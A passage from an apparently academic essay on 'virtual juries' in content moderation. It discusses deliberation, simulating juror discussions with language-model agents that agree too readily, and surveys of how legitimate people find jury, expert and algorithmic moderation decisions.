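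A virtual jury avoids the social problems of group discussion. Modeled jurors can't interrupt one another, and a shy rater's predicted score counts as much as a forceful one's. This independence is an advantage for quickly estimating what people privately think, but it is less useful for reaching a decision that someone can defend to the person it affects. Good facilitation and a mixed membership can reduce the dangers of discussion, whereas a practitioner can't add reasons to predicted scores afterward.

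### People who were not in the room

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont has an objection about minipublics (citizen panels such as citizens' assemblies) that applies even when the discussion is ideal. Supporters hope that a minipublic will show what everyone would think after studying and discussing the issue.

Suppose a minipublic begins with the same mix of opinions as the country. If the discussion works, some members change their minds, and the group no longer mirrors the country. People outside the group still hold their earlier opinions and haven't heard the arguments, so they can't tell whether they would have joined the majority or the dissenters. Expecting them to accept the outcome anyway means expecting blind deference, which Lafont considers an undemocratic shortcut. They haven't consented to this deference either, because having a chance of being picked in a lottery doesn't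 count as consent.

Trial juries bind people who took no part in their discussions, but they apply laws that citizens can debate and change through their representatives. A moderation jury that rates toxicity without a written definition sets the standard as well as reaching the verdict, so it needs more authority than a trial jury does.

Lafont's argument allows for minipublics that inform public debate. Their members can publish their reasons, and other people can then judge whether those reasons are good and make the decision themselves.

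A virtual jury avoids one part of the objection because its members never change their minds. If the raters were typical of a group to begin with, the jury's opinions still match that group's. But nobody has reconsidered those opinions, and a person who disagrees with the verdict learns nothing that might change her mind. Simulating a discussion among the jurors would bring back the original problem, because the simulated jurors would drift away from the public too. It would also create a new problem, because outsiders would be deferring to a conversation that never happened.

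### How far people move when they talk

How much a virtual jury loses without discussion depends partly on how much discussion changes people's answers. Deliberative polls measure this change in large samples. Organizers survey a random sample, give its members balanced information and time to talk, and then survey them again.

*DeliData* (2021), by Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, collects 500 discussions among 1,974 people, in groups closer to the size of a jury. The participants worked on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule to test is that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The cards to turn over are E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people get it wrong. Participants gave an answer alone, discussed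 the puzzle by text chat and answered again.

Shao analyzed 100 of these groups. The share of people with the right answer rose from 11 percent before the discussion to 33 percent after. When only a completely correct answer counted, average accuracy rose in 41 percent of the groups and fell in 4 percent. Only one group started in full agreement.

About a fifth of participants never posted a message, and the records treat their last selection as a final answer. With these participants included, 24 percent of the groups ended in full agreement, compared with 57 percent when they are excluded. Of the 24 groups that agreed with everyone included, 11 had the right answer and 13 had a wrong one. Discussion tripled the number of correct answers, but agreement was a poor sign that a group had found one.

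The transcripts contain little open dissent. *DeliData* labels 2,048 of its 14,003 messages as agreeing with someone and 111 as disagreeing, a ratio of about 18 to 1. The ratio understates dissent because people can also object by proposing a different solution, which is labeled separately. Even so, it suggests that having people talk doesn't guarantee that anyone will challenge the majority aloud.

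Shao also studied a discussion without the kind of correct answer a logic puzzle has, which makes it more comparable to disputes over whether a comment is toxic. Twenty people in a Japanese classroom, eight of whom had looked for jobs, talked in five groups about the ethics of using AI in hiring. They answered five questions on a rating scale before reading about the issue, after reading and after the discussion.

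The gap between the average answers of experienced and inexperienced participants fell 77 percent, from 2.59 to 0.60. Judging by Shao's other figures, it was still about 2.3 after the reading, so most of the change came during or after the discussion. The study had few participants and no comparison class that read without talking, so it can't show how much discussion usually changes opinions. But it does show that differences between subgroups, which jury composition treats as fixed, can shrink a lot in a short time.

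Such shifts would not always change a verdict. Suppose six jurors rate a comment at 0.6 and six rate it at 1.5. If discussion brings everyone to the midpoint, the mean remains 1.05 and the comment still counts as toxic. If the stricter jurors move further and everyone settles at 0.8, the verdict changes. A model trained on ratings that people gave individually can't predict which will happen.

Raters can also deliberate before anyone trains a model. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), crowd workers rated items by marking a range of scores instead of a single point. A facilitator then put some of them in groups of two or three. Each group could see where its members' ranges differed, discussed the difference in a live chat and wrote a guideline. The researchers added the new guidelines, five for a toxicity task and six for a word-similarity task, to the instructions for the next set of raters.

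A virtual jury could learn from labels that people gave under such guidelines. Its predictions would then reflect some of the discussion, and a platform could cite the guidelines when it explained a verdict. But most raters would be following rules that a few pairs and trios wrote, so Lafont's objection would apply. The raters could at least read the rules and object to them, so this would not be blind deference. Guidelines could also suppress the differences between raters that jury learning is meant to preserve. Some of those differences are misunderstandings that a rule can remove by clarifying a confusing phrase, but a rule about whose sense of offense counts may simply impose its writers' opinion on everyone else.

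### Replaying a discussion with language models

A platform could try to add the missing conversation by giving each of several language models a juror's predicted opinion, letting the models talk, and counting their votes at the end. Shao's main study tested something close to this by replaying the 100 human discussions of the card puzzle with language models.

Each participant had a counterpart, called an agent. In the main version of the study, the software gave each agent the answer its human had chosen before the discussion, told it to reason from that answer and defend it, and reminded it of the answer at every turn. The agent did not see the correct solution, the other participants' starting answers or anything from the real conversation. In each round it could write a message or pass, and after the discussion it had to give a final answer.

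The agents had to start from the human answers because current models solve this puzzle far better than most people do, and the agents would otherwise have agreed simply because they knew the solution. The method falls between a rater-level model and persona prompting. Each agent began with a real person's answer, but the language model determined how it argued and when it conceded.

Shao ran the discussions with two modes of the same model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a chat mode and a reasoning mode, and repeated them with three kinds of instructions and three random variations. The same code scored the human and simulated groups:

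| Outcome | Human groups | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agreement, in the 45 groups where every human posted | 51.1% | 85.2% | 95.6% |
| Members who never posted | 20.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Members with the right answer before discussion | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Members with the right answer after discussion | 33% | 58% | 85% |

The simulated groups overstated agreement by 34.1 percentage points in chat mode (95 percent confidence interval 19.3 to 48.9) and by 44.4 points in reasoning mode (29.6 to 59.3). Both intervals are wide, so the size of the overstatement is uncertain, but they lie entirely above zero.

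Shao had planned to compare all 100 groups, which gives larger gaps of 62 and 72 points, partly because the old answers of silent humans made full agreement impossible in many groups. Shao therefore stressed the 45 groups in which everyone spoke, but made that choice after seeing the results. These groups were also smaller than average, with two to five members. Another comparison, based on the answers people submitted in 98 groups, produced almost the same gaps as the 45 groups (34.0 and 43.9 points), so the choice of groups is less likely to have created the result.

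Several further tests were run to see whether there was a simpler explanation for why the agents agreed too often. The simulations normally stopped once the agents agreed, but forcing the agents to continue made little difference. Agents using a different model, Qwen3-14B, also agreed too often. They reached full agreement in 65.7 percent of all 100 groups, compared with 24 percent for the humans, counted the same way.

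To see whether the agents were just recalling a famous puzzle, Shao replaced the letters and numbers with ordinary words such as "maple" and "lantern" and kept the logic the same. Agreement stayed at 80 percent in chat mode and 98.7 percent in reasoning mode. But in reasoning mode, the share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 12 to 74 percent, so unanimity was a poor sign of good judgment.

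Agents reached agreement differently in chat mode and reasoning mode. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87 to 31 percent when Shao hid the agents' messages from one another. Exchanging messages also led more groups to agree on a wrong answer, 32 percent compared with 4.7 percent without messages. In reasoning mode, 91 percent of the groups agreed even without seeing any messages, mainly because the agents solved the original puzzle separately. So agreement among agents may have little to do with persuasion, although the transcript looks like a debate.

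Telling the chat agents to defend their starting answers reduced full agreement from 98.7 to 81.7 percent, still far above the human level. Reminding them of those answers at every turn did not reduce it further. Running more simulations would not solve the problem either, because the error is consistently toward agreement and so doesn't cancel out.

For a virtual jury, such an error could hide the disagreement the method was meant to reveal. Suppose seven predicted jurors would remove a post and five would keep it. If a simulated discussion turned this into a vote of twelve to none, the verdict might be the same, but the platform would seem to have much stronger support. The five raters behind the minority votes would have no chance to say they had not been persuaded.

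The direction of the error is less clear for moderation. When Shao simulated the Japanese classroom discussion, the agents' opinions changed too little. In two of the three versions, the gap between experienced and inexperienced participants closed by only about a third as much as it had among the humans. The remaining gap was about 1.9, compared with 0.60 for the humans. In the third version, which reminded agents of their opinions at every turn, the gap closed by 64 percent as much as it had among the humans. This is odd, because one would expect reminders to make the agents less likely to change their opinions.

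Shao treats the classroom result as a description of one small case, with 20 people and a single run of each version. Neither of the first two versions showed a change that Shao could distinguish from chance. Moderation resembles the hiring discussion more than the card puzzle, so simulated jurors might exaggerate differences between groups, whereas the puzzle agents erased them. Checking this would require comparing simulated jurors with real moderation discussions.

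### Simulated jurors and a real citizen jury

A simulated discussion will also go wrong if the participants start from the wrong opinions. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, asked hundreds of mock jurors to rate how incriminating four pieces of criminal evidence were, from 0 to 10. They then used persona prompting, giving three language models the jurors' demographic profiles and asking how those jurors would rate the evidence. Neither the jurors nor the models deliberated.

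Individual human ratings differed from their group's mean by an average of 2.03 points. The models' average errors were 2.52 points for GPT-4.1, 2.93 for Gemini 2.5 and 3.36 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's ratings were too low by an average of 2.34 points, while Gemini's were too high by 0.81. If every simulated juror underrates the evidence, a discussion among them has no one to correct the error. Newer models may do better, since these three date from 2025. Training an openly available model on the human ratings also improved it substantially, which fits the earlier evidence that models need people's recorded judgments.

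Some scholars of deliberation propose a more modest role for simulations. For example, a language model would write a discussion of mental health in schools among an invented parent, school counselor, student and legislator. Trainee facilitators could practice by joining the conversation, and citizens or officials could use it to find arguments they had missed. These scholars want simulations to assist human deliberation and oppose using them to make decisions in its place. They also accept that simulated conversations are tidier than real ones and that researchers need to compare them with human groups.

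The software doesn't have to represent real people as accurately for these uses, because an invented argument can be worth considering even if no real person would have made it. Shao's findings still suggest some caution, since a facilitator who has practiced only with agents that nearly always speak and soon agree may not know what to do when a fifth of the participants stay silent.

Real deliberation has its own problems, including participants dropping out. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizen jury in Brussels, where residents considered an imagined AI system that would decide who gets electricity during a shortage. Recruiters found about 100 interested people online and in the street, and software selected 20 of them to match the region's population. Jurors were paid to meet for eight hours on each of three weekend days. Fourteen people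 came to the first session, twelve to the second and nine to the last.

Fewer than half of the selected jurors took part in the final session. Even a carefully selected jury stops being representative if some groups drop out more than others. This jury was also drawn from volunteers, some of whom were already interested in AI or civic projects, so it left out people who didn't want to take part. A virtual jury doesn't lose jurors, but it has much the same problem with self-selection because its raters also chose to respond to an invitation.

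The organizers shaped the discussion as well. They invited two academics, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, but nobody with practical experience from the local groups that share energy. The AI system didn't exist, so nobody could tell jurors what data it would use or how it would decide when they asked. In one exercise, jurors had to choose which of two fictional households should receive electricity. They talked about solidarity and vulnerability, and came to see that some of these choices might be too complex for an AI system to make.

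The jury finally produced a list of seven principles, including fairness, privacy and transparency. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that it looked much like the abstract lists that experts and companies write without consulting anyone. The residents themselves had agreed on these principles, so the list has a better claim to represent their views. But after three days of discussion, they had not produced a rule that an engineer could apply to a particular household.

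The most serious limit was that, because the research project was about AI, the organizers told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether anyone should use AI for this purpose at all. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". Deliberation controlled this way can give a decision more authority than it deserves, as can a virtual jury whose practitioner chooses the question, the jurors and the threshold.

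But the Brussels juror could see that the question was too narrow and say so in a questionnaire, which a modeled juror cannot do.

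## Surveys and experiments on perceived legitimacy

Researchers can also survey people who never served on a jury about whether they would accept its decisions. They have done this for both juries of real users and virtual juries. The studies of real juries are a good place to start, because virtual juries use the same format and people's opinions of it will probably carry over in part.

### Juries of real users

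Fan and Zhang (2020), in *Digital Juries*, recruited 82 people to act as jurors on content moderation cases, in groups of six. They compared three procedures:

- Under the status quo, the platform decided alone, and participants saw its decision and its reasons.
- On a blind-voting jury, each juror separately scored the content's toxicity and recommended what to do about it.
- On a deliberating jury, the jurors talked in a chat room for at least four minutes before voting.

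Participants rated the juries higher than the status quo on legitimacy, trust, equality, fairness and care, but not on efficacy. Fifty-five percent liked the status quo least. Those who preferred the status quo valued its speed and trusted the expertise of paid moderators and algorithms. Participants disagreed about whether a platform should have to enforce a jury's decision or could treat it as advice.

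The blind-voting jury is the closest of the three to a virtual jury, since its members never heard one another's reasons. Its good ratings are therefore encouraging, although participants thought the deliberating jury showed more care. But these participants had served as jurors, and they said having a say made the process more legitimate. A virtual jury doesn't give its users a say, and the raters it models have only filled in a survey.

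Most users of a large platform never serve on a jury or have a post removed. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) surveyed 93 such bystanders, all US Facebook users recruited through Mechanical Turk. They started with 58 real posts that might break Facebook's rules on violence, hate speech or misinformation, asked 56 other users which should come down, and kept nine that divided opinion.

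Each participant saw four decisions, one each from a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel and a jury of Facebook users. The researchers randomized both the posts and whether each one stayed up. Participants then rated five statements from 1 to 5: that they were satisfied with how the process had handled the decision, that it could be trusted, that it could be fair and impartial, that Facebook should keep using it, and that it should be the authority making such decisions. The sum of the five ratings is a legitimacy score between 5 and 25.

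Pan and colleagues found that expert panels scored 1.68 points higher than juries and 1.81 points higher than algorithms. They had expected juries to score higher than expert panels because juries are more democratic. The difference between juries and algorithms was 0.13 points with a standard error of 0.62, so the experiment can't show which one people prefer.

At the end, participants named the processes they trusted most and least and those they found most and least impartial. A few named more than one:

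| Process | Most trusted | Least trusted | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Participants were almost evenly divided on whether they trusted juries. Supporters liked having several people decide, since that can reduce bias. Critics worried that jurors would follow their own beliefs, or that random selection was not enough to keep unsuitable people out. One participant complained that a random jury would be full of middle-aged people because Facebook is full of them. Few participants gave a jury's independence from the platform as a reason for supporting juries, although Pan and colleagues had expected it to matter.

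A virtual jury is both a jury and an algorithm, and it isn't obvious which of the two people would judge it like. About half of those who called the algorithm the most impartial process said it had no beliefs or agenda of its own. That advantage would be hard to claim for jury learning, which exists to reproduce people's beliefs. People could also complain that it misses context and nuance, as they often do about algorithms. But a platform can choose its modeled jurors more carefully than a random draw would, which might reassure people who worry about vetting. Pan and colleagues described the jury and the algorithm as separate processes, so their results don't show how people would judge a combination.

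The participants belonged to the population that the juries would be drawn from, but no model predicted their views. Eighty percent were White and 3 percent, about three people, were Black. Some of the posts concerned racism, and readers can learn almost nothing from a sample like this about how people targeted by such posts would view a jury.

### Agreement with the outcome

In Pan and colleagues' data, whether participants liked a decision mattered far more to its perceived legitimacy than the process behind it. Participants' views of how well the outcome matched what they wanted were measured on a five-point scale. Each step up was associated with 1.87 more points of legitimacy, a rise of about 7.4 points out of a possible 20 from one end of the scale to the other. Replacing a jury with an expert panel made less difference than a single step.

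By these estimates, a user who fully agrees with a jury's decision will rate the jury nearly 6 points higher than an expert panel whose decision they fully reject. Agreement with the outcome alone explained 27 percent of the variation in scores.

Part of this connection is built into the measure, because one of the five statements is about satisfaction with the decision. But Pan and colleagues analyzed each statement separately and got consistent results, so agreement affected more than satisfaction. Many participants explained their ratings entirely by their opinions of the post and the decision.

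Political scientists who study courts distinguish support for a particular decision from "diffuse support", the goodwill that leads people to tolerate decisions they dislike. Pan and colleagues cite *Bush v. Gore*, in which the Supreme Court settled the 2000 presidential election. People complied quickly, and the court's standing did not measurably suffer.

If users felt this kind of goodwill toward juries, disagreeing with a decision should have lowered a jury's score less than an algorithm's. The researchers found no reliable difference among the four processes in how much disagreement lowered scores. However, the sample was small and could have missed a moderate difference, and participants read only a short description of each process, so they had little chance to develop goodwill.

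A platform that wants to use a virtual jury on contested comments may have trouble measuring the jury's legitimacy. Gordon and colleagues found that the juries designed by moderators in their study tended to reverse decisions on divisive comments, where any verdict will disappoint many people. A jury that shares a community's opinions will probably get good ratings from that community, so a survey could measure agreement with the verdicts rather than respect for the process. Surveying only people who wanted the opposite outcome would be a better test.

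### Features that make a lay jury more acceptable

Expert panels can't review every post on a large platform, so it matters whether the public sees juries of ordinary people as equally legitimate. *Essays on Content Moderation Interventions for Addressing Online Misinformation*, an MIT dissertation, reports a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of Americans. Respondents judged hypothetical panels of experts or laypeople that would decide whether online content was harmfully misleading. For comparison, some respondents considered an alternative without jurors, such as a computer algorithm. The experiment also randomly varied the panel's size, the qualifications its members needed and whether they discussed the content.

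Respondents again considered experts more legitimate than a basic jury of laypeople or an algorithm. But they rated a lay jury more highly if it was larger, represented the nation, balanced the political parties, required its members to have relevant knowledge, or let them talk to each other. A lay jury with the best combination of features was rated about as legitimate as an expert panel. Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, but still preferred experts to a basic lay jury.

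A virtual jury can easily supply some of these features. It can have a hundred modeled jurors as easily as twelve and balance their politics exactly, provided the dataset contains enough raters of each kind. It could also require knowledge if the dataset recorded what raters know, but it can't supply discussion. It is also unclear whether people would see a platform as more legitimate for using a large, balanced jury once they learned that the jurors were predictions, because the respondents were judging juries of real people who read the post.

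The topic may also have favored experts, because whether a claim about a vaccine is misleading depends partly on facts that specialists know better. It is harder to say who is an expert on whether a joke is insulting. The sample represented the American public, from which the lay juries would also have come, but the experiment did not model anyone's judgments.

### The survey on jury learning

Gordon and colleagues asked their 18 moderators and a separate group of ordinary platform users how legitimate they found jury learning, which uses a virtual jury, and a standard classifier. Both groups first read a detailed explanation of each method.

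The paper's main text doesn't report whether respondents found the jury more legitimate, or by how much. Gordon and colleagues put those results in the supplementary materials. The main text does state that the jury metaphor offers "legitimacy and interpretability benefits" in fully algorithmic settings, shortly after citing research on juries of real platform members. That research can't support the claim on its own, because the people in Fan and Zhang's study had taken part in the juries, which modeled jurors don't do.

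The study's design also limits what the answers could show. Respondents had just designed a jury in the same survey, so they were assessing a system they had helped shape. An ordinary user whose comment is removed has had no such role. The moderators also rated jury learning without seeing any verdicts from their juries, because the researchers ran those juries on actual comments only after the study ended. Agreement with the outcome strongly affected ratings in the Facebook survey, so the moderators' opinions might have changed once they saw the verdicts.

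Eight moderators expected the jury to capture the views of minority groups better than the current algorithm did. That expectation is a reason to find the system legitimate, but members of those groups are better placed to confirm it. Some moderators belonged to groups they were seating, such as non-binary people, while others were filling seats for groups they didn't belong to. The survey did not show any of the moderators a prediction about themselves.

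### Predictions shown to people who had lost a vote

A more recent experiment did show people predictions of their own views, and included only people who disliked the outcome. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied how to achieve "losers' consent", in which people on the losing side of a decision still accept it as legitimate. They recruited 181 people with work experience in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and aimed for a balance of liberals, moderates and conservatives.

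About half of the participants first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer. It asked about their lives, then about the minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and the choice between domestic and foreign workers. In a second phase, a week later for those who had given interviews, everyone voted on three proposals:

- to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour
- to use race and gender in hiring decisions to combat inequality
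- to have companies strongly prioritize domestic applicants

About half of the participants then explored a display of other people's positions, while the rest went straight to the result. This gave four groups:

| | Saw the display | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an interview | 42 | 48 |
| Gave no interview | 44 | 47 |

The display showed each interviewed person as a small figure on a chart. A language model, GPT-4.1, estimated from that person's interview how strongly they would support the proposal, from 0 to 100. The estimate set how far to the right the figure stood, and the relevance of the person's experiences set its height. A dashed line marked the average predicted support. Participants had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support. They could read a short biography and parts of the interview, and hear the person's own voice. On average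 they opened four profiles and listened for six minutes.

Participants who had been interviewed also saw their own figure on the chart, next to a control labeled "Disagree with prediction?" that let them move the figure to where they thought it belonged.

These predictions resemble those of a rater-level model more than those from persona prompting, because each was based on what the person had said. Fulay and colleagues checked them against the votes that participants cast before seeing the display. The model correctly predicted which side of a proposal people were on 82 percent of the time (81, 81 and 84 percent for the three proposals). Its predictions were off by an average of 17 points on the 100-point scale.

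An accuracy of 82 percent means the model misclassified about 16 of the roughly 90 people interviewed on each proposal. The task was easier than predicting a rater's reaction to a new comment, because the interviewer had asked participants how they felt about companies favoring local over foreign applicants, which is nearly the same question as the third proposal. The accuracy is also hard to judge without knowing how evenly people voted. If 70 percent opposed a proposal, a model that predicted opposition for everyone would be right 70 percent of the time.

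After the display, or right after voting for those who did not see it, participants read whether the proposal had passed, along with a majority vote and a brief justification. They answered questions about each result and took a longer survey at the end. The effects of the display below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

| Outcome | Effect of the display | 90 percent confidence interval | p-value |
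|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 | below .001 |
| Trust in the outcome | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 | below .001 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 | .06 |
| Sense that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 | .06 |
| Support for the policy itself | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 | .32 |

An effect of 0.71 is large for this kind of study. It would move a typical participant from the middle of the group to above about three-quarters of it. The display did this without persuading people that the policy was right, as losers' consent requires. The effect on willingness to comply was half as large and was not significant at the usual .05 level. Compliance is closer than trust to what authority requires, but participants in this experiment could say they would comply without having to do so, because no policy was going to take effect.

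The experiment can't show whether the predictions contributed to any of this, because the display combined them with biographies, recorded voices and questions that encouraged participants to imagine how others would vote. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effects of these features. In follow-up interviews, participants mostly praised the voices. One said that hearing people made them "seem like actual real people behind opinions". Jury learning has no recordings of its raters, who provided only scores and survey answers.

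Participants had also voted themselves, and the result page presented the decision as the majority's, so they weren't asked to accept a decision that software had reached by counting predictions. In follow-up interviews, they were comfortable with AI collecting and summarizing opinions but did not want it to make the final decision, especially when the stakes were high.

### Less effect on the people being modeled

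The gain in trust was concentrated among people whom the software had not modeled. Fulay and colleagues estimated the effects with the equation

*Y* = β₀ + β₁·*AI* + β₂·*Viz* + β₃·(*AI* × *Viz*) + controls

where *Y* is a participant's answer, *AI* is 1 for people who gave an interview and 0 for others, and *Viz* is 1 for people who saw the display and 0 for others. For someone who gave no interview, *AI* is 0, so the display changes the answer by β₂. For someone who did, it changes the answer by β₂ + β₃.

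The 0.71 for trust is β₂, so it applies to people who gave no interview. β₃ for trust was −0.53 (90 percent confidence interval −0.95 to −0.11). The display therefore raised trust by only about 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18 among people who had given an interview and whose own predicted position was on the chart. If that estimate is as uncertain as the first one, about 0.3 in either direction, the display may have had no effect on their trust. The effect on how much people felt they had learned about the topic also shrank, from 0.93 to 0.21.

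Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed participants felt more invested and reacted more strongly when the decision went against them. That is plausible, since they had spent 45 minutes explaining their views. Some may also have disliked seeing a machine's prediction of their views, particularly the minority whose position it got wrong. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because every interviewed participant who saw the display also saw a prediction about themselves.

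These participants matter most for a virtual jury. Someone who gave no interview resembles a platform user looking at a panel of strangers, while someone who gave one is closer to a rater whose predicted opinion appears on the screen. The large increase in trust occurred among people who gave no interview. Even for those who gave one, the comparison is loose, because the chart plotted individuals and was not presented as showing what women or Black Americans think as a group.

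The one clear benefit of the interview alone was that people felt more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations (0.25 to 0.76) among those who did not see the display. One interviewee said, "I did feel heard... I really did". A participant who had only voted envied the interviewees because she felt their votes had more behind them. But some people who saw their figure on the chart wondered whether anyone else had opened it.

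Asking raters to explain their judgments might make them feel better about a virtual jury, even if the explanations never reached the model. Such a result would need careful interpretation because feeling heard, though valuable to raters, doesn't show that what they said made any difference.

### Trust in a staged vote

In this experiment, the researchers made every vote on a proposal go against the participant's opinion. They did so because people scrutinize a process's fairness most when they lose, and because random or real outcomes would have left some participants with no losing result to accept.

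The researchers prepared different sets of profiles in advance so that the display would match the result. Suppose Alice supports the $30 minimum wage and Bob opposes it. Alice would see profiles with low average predicted support and then read that the proposal had failed. Bob would see profiles with high average predicted support and then read that it had passed. Each profile came from a real interview, but the balance of opinion depended on which set the software showed. Participants could move their own figure by correcting a prediction, but this couldn't change the outcome.

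Alice and Bob can't both have lost the same vote, so there was no single decision on the minimum wage for them to trust, and no majority behind it. Yet people who saw the display trusted the outcome more and felt they better understood how it had come about, although their new belief about its origin was false. One participant who had not been interviewed valued the process because "I could see how people voted", but the chart showed predicted support from people chosen to match the result.

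Another participant nearly discovered this when they suspected that the percentages "were not real". They then heard their own recording among the profiles and concluded that the process was genuine. This was a reasonable inference, since the recording was genuine, but using real profiles doesn't guarantee that the reported majority is real.

Perceived legitimacy can therefore rise even when the thing that would justify it is missing. If a majority vote gives authority to a decision, it does so because a majority voted for it, and here none had. The Facebook survey shows a milder version of this gap. Participants gave higher scores to decisions labeled "expert" than to those labeled "jury", even though no expert panel had looked at any of the posts and the researchers had drawn each outcome at random.

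Any experiment with invented decisions separates belief from fact, and people can be deceived about elections too, so this result doesn't count against the display itself. An honest version, with every profile included and a real tally, might earn the same trust and deserve it. The results are also useful to a platform that already has good grounds for its authority and wants people to recognize them. But the platform can't use high ratings as those grounds, because an arranged display can produce high ratings too. The ratings would be better evidence if respondents knew how the profiles were chosen and could check the count.

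In follow-up interviews, participants asked to see who had voted and how, to read why a proposal had failed, and to have some assurance that a credible body had examined the process. One objected that majority support was not a reason, because it did not show whether the policy was good for business. Those who had seen no display were the most suspicious of the system, and one correctly called it "rigged".

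Pan and colleagues point out that transparency doesn't always increase trust, and that users may become more skeptical of algorithms as they learn what the algorithms can actually do. A platform that judged its virtual jury by survey results would then have a reason to explain less. It could show users a varied panel of jurors, with their backgrounds and predicted votes, and leave out that someone had adjusted the panel until it gave the desired verdict.

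## Studies in which people judge predictions made in their name

People can trust a process without accepting the judgments it attributes to them personally. To find out whether someone endorses a prediction, researchers have to show it to that person and let them reject it. The food-donation project did this with most of its participants.

### Choosing a model of oneself

The *WeBuildAI* researchers worked for a year with three employees of 412 Food Rescue, eight people from organizations that received food, six volunteers and six donors. A couple who took part together are counted as one of these 23 participants. Fifteen participants completed every individual session, and the other eight left after one or two because their schedules or jobs changed.

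In the first session, participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organizations should get a donation. Each question described the organizations by factors such as travel time, neighborhood poverty and weeks since the last delivery. Software then learned how much weight each participant gave to each factor. It estimated the value that participant *i* places on an option as

*μᵢ*(*x*) = *βᵢ* · *x*

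where *x* lists the option's features and *βᵢ* lists the participant's weights. The model allows a person's sense of an option's value to vary randomly around this figure, so an occasional contrary choice doesn't upset it.

In the second session, participants wrote explicit rules by assigning points to each factor, tried the rules on a few cases and adjusted them. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their learned models.

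The third session tested endorsement. Participants had answered 50 new questions beforehand. A researcher showed them graphs of both models, labeled only "Model X" and "Model Y", and went through every new question on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. The participant chose the model that better represented their thinking and learned afterwards which was which.

Ten participants chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. Many of the ten had built the learned model last, so it matched their current thinking. Others found it weighed the factors with more nuance. Four of the five who preferred their rules said the rules covered all the factors that mattered to them and no others.

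The researchers published both models' accuracy on the new questions for 14 of the 15 people. On average, the learned models matched 83 percent of a person's answers and the explicit rules matched 78 percent. The learned model was more accurate for ten people, the rules were more accurate for three, and the two tied for one.

This is stronger evidence of individual endorsement than a survey about a process, because participants chose between two models after seeing where each made wrong predictions about them. But they had to pick one, so they may have chosen a model only because the other was worse. The researchers do report that participants felt confident in the models they had built.

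The final algorithm also included the models of eight people who left before the session in which participants compared and chose models. These models predicted their owners' answers with an average accuracy of 82 percent. They made up more than a third of the 23 models and included four of the six that voted for donors.

In the last session, participants watched the combined models recommend organizations for sample donations. The display listed the top twelve, with their total scores and average ranks among staff, recipients, volunteers and donors. Participants said that involving several groups made the algorithm fairer, and nearly all were glad that an employee would still make the final decision. Seven participants wanted to see each group's first choice, which often didn't make the top twelve.

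The researchers also ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. It spread them more evenly than the staff had, and the median trip was 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. But the system was not yet in use, so participants had endorsed only their own models, the voting method and a few sample recommendations.

### Why someone might reject an accurate model

One participant, who directed a shelter and food pantry, chose the less accurate model. His learned model matched 45 of his 50 new answers, and his own rules matched 38. He preferred the rules because he didn't trust his answers. He thought a policy should come from principles, and that judging one case after another was a poor way to find them. If he was right that some of his answers were mistakes, an accuracy test would count a model as correct for reproducing them.

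Other volunteers rejected patterns the software had found in their answers, such as a preference that grew steadily with an organization's size. One volunteer had sometimes favored large organizations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing rules that size shouldn't matter. A model trained on the earlier answers could have predicted that volunteer's habits well and still used a factor they now considered irrelevant.

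The method of asking also affected what people seemed to believe. Many participants found the paired comparisons emotional because they thought of real organizations, while one said that writing rules felt "robotic". An employee of 412 Food Rescue gave most weight to poverty and income in her rules, but her learned model weighted travel time heavily. She liked the rules because they pushed her beyond day-to-day concerns, but she chose the learned model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. The pantry director faced a similar conflict between principles and case-by-case answers and settled it the opposite way, so their past answers alone could not have shown which model either of them would endorse.

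Jury learning uses only case-by-case ratings. Its raters never had the chance to state a rule, compare it with their scores and decide which better reflected their views.

A model can also reach a person's usual answer through a different process from the person's own. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants discussed which facts about a patient were relevant, then chose between two patients in each of three cases and explained their choices.

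Half of them used thresholds or otherwise treated a fact as more than a simple quantity. For one participant, it mattered whether a patient had children, but not whether there were one or two. Others began to care about time on the waiting list when it approached five years, because they had learned that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Some gave a fact more weight in one case than in another, such as one participant who relied more on waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar.

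A linear model, which adds a fixed amount for each child and each year of life gained, can't represent these ways of thinking. Suppose someone gives priority to patients who have children and otherwise chooses whoever would gain more years of life. Patient A has two children and would gain 10 years, while patient B has one child and would gain 12. Both have children, so this person chooses B. A linear model that counts each child as three years scores A at 16 and B at 15, so it chooses A. The model could still agree with the person in most cases where only one patient has children.

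More flexible software can learn thresholds and might predict the right patient every time, but that would not satisfy the participant who said of AI systems, "They don't have my thought process." Keswani and colleagues argue that people may reasonably care how a model reaches a moral judgment, as well as whether it matches theirs. Their participants did not see models of themselves, so the interviews show why people might reject an accurate prediction, but not how often they would.

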